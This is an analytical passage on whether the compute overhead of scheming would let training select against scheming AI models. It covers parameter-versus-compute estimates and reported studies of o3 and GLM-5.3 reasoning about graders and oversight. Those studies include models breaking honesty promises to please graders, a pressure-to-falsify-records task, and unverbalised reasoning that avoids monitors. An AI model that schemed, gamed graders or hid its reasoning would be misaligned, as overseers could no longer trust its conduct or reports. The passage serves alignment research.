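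To estimate how many parameters scheming could save, Carlsmith assumes that a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters for concepts as complex as "honesty", and that it represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model. Even a schemer whose goal took a single parameter could save at most that million by not having honesty as its goal.

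The real saving is probably much smaller, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty to fake it. Once the concept is in the model, making it the goal may take only a pointer that picks it out from the model's other concepts. Picking one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes 50 bits, or 50 parameters at one parameter per bit.

The simplicity argument would prevail only if saving 0.0001% of the parameters mattered more than losing 0.1% of the compute. Carlsmith finds this implausible but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and asks readers for better figures, including for the trade-off between parameters and serial steps.

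### Converting compute into parameters

Comparing the two percentages directly assumes that a 1% loss of compute equals a 1% loss of parameters, which is an elasticity σ of 1. Most measured values of σ are between about 0.2 and 0.5. The table multiplies these values by the 0.1% overhead. Carlsmith did not make this calculation, which combines the overhead estimate with rates from much smaller models.

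| σ | Equivalent loss of size | Loss in a trillion-parameter model | Multiple of the goal's one million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct comparison) | 0.1% | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 500 million | 500 |
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 200 million | 200 |
| 0.07 (lowest value for loops) | 0.007% | 70 million | 70 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001% | 1 million | 1 |

The conversion shrinks the gap from 1,000-fold to between 200- and 500-fold, so Carlsmith's conclusion still holds. The two sides would be equal only if σ fell to about 0.001. A σ near zero is possible on tasks where extra compute no longer helps, but nearly all training tasks would have to be like this for the average σ to be that low. If the goal takes just 50 parameters, the gap is at least 4 million-fold.

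The assumed number of layers matters more than the choice of σ within the usual range. Carlsmith mentions a report that GPT-4 has about 120 layers. At the same ten steps per layer, such a network performs only 1,200 steps, so a ten-step decision takes 0.83% of them. Using that share of the steps is equivalent to losing 1.7 to 4.2 billion parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

### Inside a single forward pass

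Carlsmith's estimate concerns sequential steps within one forward pass, so the rates for loops fit it better than those for repeated sampling. The laws and designs for loops gave values of σ between 0.07 and 0.58, equivalent to losing 70 to 580 million parameters.

Even loops do not match Carlsmith's network exactly, because a looped model can lose a loop and keep all its parameters. Carlsmith's network runs each layer once, and ten steps fill one of its 1,000 layers. If the task cannot use that layer, the network loses the layer's billion parameters along with the compute. The direct comparison is then about right, and the gap is 1,000-fold after all.

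The gap could close if the decision takes up only a small part of the layer while the rest works on the task. In a standard design, a layer with a billion parameters has about 37,000 neurons in its feed-forward part, each with about 18,000 parameters. The million parameters saved by a simpler goal correspond to about 55 neurons. If the scheming reasoning needs fewer neurons than that, it uses fewer parameters than the simpler goal saves. Carlsmith mentions the possibility of parallel reasoning, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had suggested, but does not estimate its effect. Nobody knows how many neurons such a decision would need, and this uncertainty is a bigger problem for the speed argument than a low σ.

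The conversion also covers only effects on performance. Carlsmith considers the possibility that gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in training, favours simple goals even when they bring no extra reward. An exchange rate cannot measure how strong that preference would be.

### Cached decisions, repeated checks and covert work

Training could store the conclusion "do well in training" directly in a model's parameters, so the model wouldn't have to reach it again on every forward pass. But if the stored conclusion takes as many parameters as a concept, it cancels the saving from the simpler goal. Carlsmith adds that training might then keep the conclusion, which produces good behaviour, and remove the long-term goal that led to it. The model would no longer be a schemer.

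A reasoning model can instead write its decision down once and read it for the rest of the task. The table shows four invented cases for a trillion-parameter model that always reaches its token limit, calculated with 0.43, the elasticity for reasoning models when tokens are limited.

| Extra reasoning | Share of tokens | Equivalent loss of parameters | Multiple of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, once in a 20,000-token task | 0.1% | 430 million | 430 |
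| 20 tokens, once in a million-token task | 0.002% | 8.6 million | 9 |
| 50 tokens of checking in every 5,000-token step | 1% | 4.3 billion | 4,300 |
| Covert work throughout the task | 10% | 44 billion | 44,000 |

At this rate, a single 20-token decision would use less compute than the goal's million parameters once a task exceeded 8.6 million tokens. Repeated checks, however, don't take up a smaller share of the compute in longer tasks. A schemer that checks often has less capacity left for its task, while one that checks rarely may miss its chance and meanwhile help people improve their safeguards.

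Covert work also directly lowers the reward when it makes the result worse in a way the grader can detect. Until a clear opportunity comes, a schemer can avoid this by behaving like a model that only wants reward. Such a model also reasons about its graders, so the schemer's only overhead relative to it is reasoning about its longer-term goal. The schemer's overhead is larger relative to a model that simply does the task.

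Carlsmith suggests that developers could discourage scheming by giving models less time or compute. But a tight limit also restricts useful reasoning, so it may make the model less capable.

### Can training detect so small a difference?

The speed argument works only if training is sensitive to small amounts of waste. Carlsmith calls the room for waste "slack" and thinks differences of 0.1% in compute or 0.0001% in parameters could easily disappear in the noise. The length of the chain of thought that developers allow, or when they stop training, may have a larger effect.

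Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, removing 500 million parameters from a trillion-parameter model raises its loss by about 0.000006, and removing one million raises it by about 0.00000001.

The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, because the outcome of each attempt depends partly on chance. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes training for competitive programming in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. Each training step used 512 solutions, 32 for each of 16 problems.

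Suppose that doubling the tokens raises a success rate of about 50% by 10 percentage points. A 0.1% overhead then lowers it by 0.014 points. If half of the solutions had the overhead, it would take about 48 million solutions, or 94,000 training steps, for the difference in success rate to equal one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. A similar calculation applies to gradient descent, because the effect of a consistent push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the net effect of random pushes grows only with its square root.

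A length penalty can make the overhead much easier to detect. On problems that the model always solves, rewards differ only because of solution length. If the lengths typically vary by 3,000 tokens, an extra 20 tokens produce a difference of one standard error after about 90,000 solutions to such problems, or 176 steps' worth. Detection works only if the model sometimes leaves out the extra tokens. If every solution contains them, they add the same penalty to each, and training has no better alternative to reinforce.

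Training without a length penalty can even add waste. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. As its accuracy rose, the model more often repeated and rechecked answers it had already found. Successful solutions contained more repetition than unsuccessful ones to the same question, so training may have reinforced the repetition along with the useful steps. It could reinforce a short scheming passage in the same way.

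Penalising particular words during training can greatly reduce their use. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the model meant to answer without long reasoning, for which the developers reduced the reward for correct solutions containing words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, its maths solutions contained 0.6 of these words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The solutions were also about 3.4 times shorter, so the words' rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21. Developers have no comparable list of words that mark scheming, and even with such a list, a model could learn to avoid the words without giving up the reasoning.

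### The case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of its R1 model, with reinforcement learning and did not train its chains of thought to look harmless. The LessWrong post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that the extra time scheming takes probably doesn't matter for such a model. It proposes an experiment that starts with a model that writes a short scheming passage at the beginning of its chain of thought, then trains it about as much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, with a mild penalty on length. The post gives a 75% probability that the passage would survive.

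The two reasons it gives are slack and poor exploration, where the model rarely tries solutions without the passage. The calculations above support both. According to the post, R1's reinforcement learning took about 10,000 steps. If these were similar in size to the programming steps, they would be far too few for a 0.1% overhead to be detectable through accuracy. They could be enough for it to be detectable through a length penalty, but only if the model often left the passage out.

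The post still argues that scheming is less likely than its author would have guessed in 2022, for reasons other than speed. R1-Zero's chains of thought showed no traces of scheming in regular training environments. Most of the model's knowledge comes from human text, where someone working hard on a maths problem is rarely plotting at the same time, and reinforcement learning adds only a few megabytes of information. The same parameters produce both short answers and long reasoning, so harmless behaviour in one tends to carry over to the other. The post puts the probability of scheming at about 15% for the first models that can speed up alignment research tenfold, down from about 25%.

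Some of its other predictions would test these reasons:

| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| If a model starts out guessing how its reward works, training makes the guesses more accurate but not much more malicious | 75% |
| Teaching a model to scheme when it reasons takes at least 1.5 times as many samples if it must also behave well when it answers directly | 80% |
| Telling a model to think about the process behind its training data does not make it learn faster | 90% |
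| Older models can follow the topics in at least 99% of chains of thought from ordinary models trained in 2025 and 2026 | 70% |

In a reply, a researcher who had studied OpenAI's o3 disputed the claim that chains of thought look harmless. In many environments, a late training checkpoint of o3 had tried at length to guess what the reward was, and its reasoning became harder to read as training went on. The post's author answered that these environments contained pressures towards scheming, and limited the claim to regular training environments. The researcher countered that developers would use environments like these for alignment training. The researcher thinks current models don't scheme because they lack hidden long-term goals, and that they lack such goals because developers don't yet often train them on long tasks.

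### How often models reason about graders and oversight

Recent measurements count how many answers contain reasoning about training or oversight, which gives only indirect evidence of how many tokens it uses. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), researchers at OpenAI looked for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is in. During o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, such reasoning became more common in tests of both alignment and capabilities. The table compares a late checkpoint with the released model:

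| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Record-keeping task with pressure to falsify the records | 54.9% | 2.7% |

It was very rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic and about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

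Suppose that a tenth of the tokens in each affected answer go to such reasoning. In ChatGPT traffic, it would take up an average of 0.003% of tokens, equivalent to losing 13 million parameters from a trillion-parameter model at the exchange rate for reasoning models. On the impossible software task, it would take up 5.8%, equivalent to losing about 25 billion. The share of tokens spent on scheming could vary just as widely between situations.

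These figures are upper limits on the overhead in the reasoning counted, because thinking about a grader is not always a waste. It can help the model earn reward, and training then favours it despite the tokens it uses. On the record-keeping task, such thinking became more common during training while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model either dropped other reasoning to make room for it or used very few tokens on it.

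In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether beliefs about graders change what a model does. They trained copies of o3 checkpoints on invented documents. Some copies were given documents claiming that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The others were given documents claiming the reverse. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a programming task. Copies of a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if they believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if they believed it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

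Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders, although reasoning about them can take compute. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants can behave exactly like one that shares its developers' intentions. Training then has no difference in behaviour to penalise. The extra compute spent on reasoning would be the only disadvantage left, and the speed argument depends on whether training can detect it.

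Scheming, unlike reward seeking, requires a goal beyond the current task. Højmark and Newman (2026) give a closer example in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They found that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, how its actions might change future models through training. A schemer would need the same kind of reasoning to protect its goals, though in these cases the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers shared. Højmark and Newman think this reasoning probably grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. If so, training can produce the reasoning that scheming requires because a related habit is useful, even if scheming itself brings no benefit.

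Counts of written reasoning also miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down. In targeted tests by Højmark and colleagues, o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they acted to please the grader without writing about it. On the record-keeping task, OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell whether the drop from 54.9% to 2.7% meant that o3 had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped mentioning it. Carlsmith sees initial evidence in a later experiment that models can reason like schemers entirely inside forward passes. Such reasoning uses no extra tokens, so a length penalty would not affect it. The capacity it uses would depend on how much of each layer it takes away from the task.
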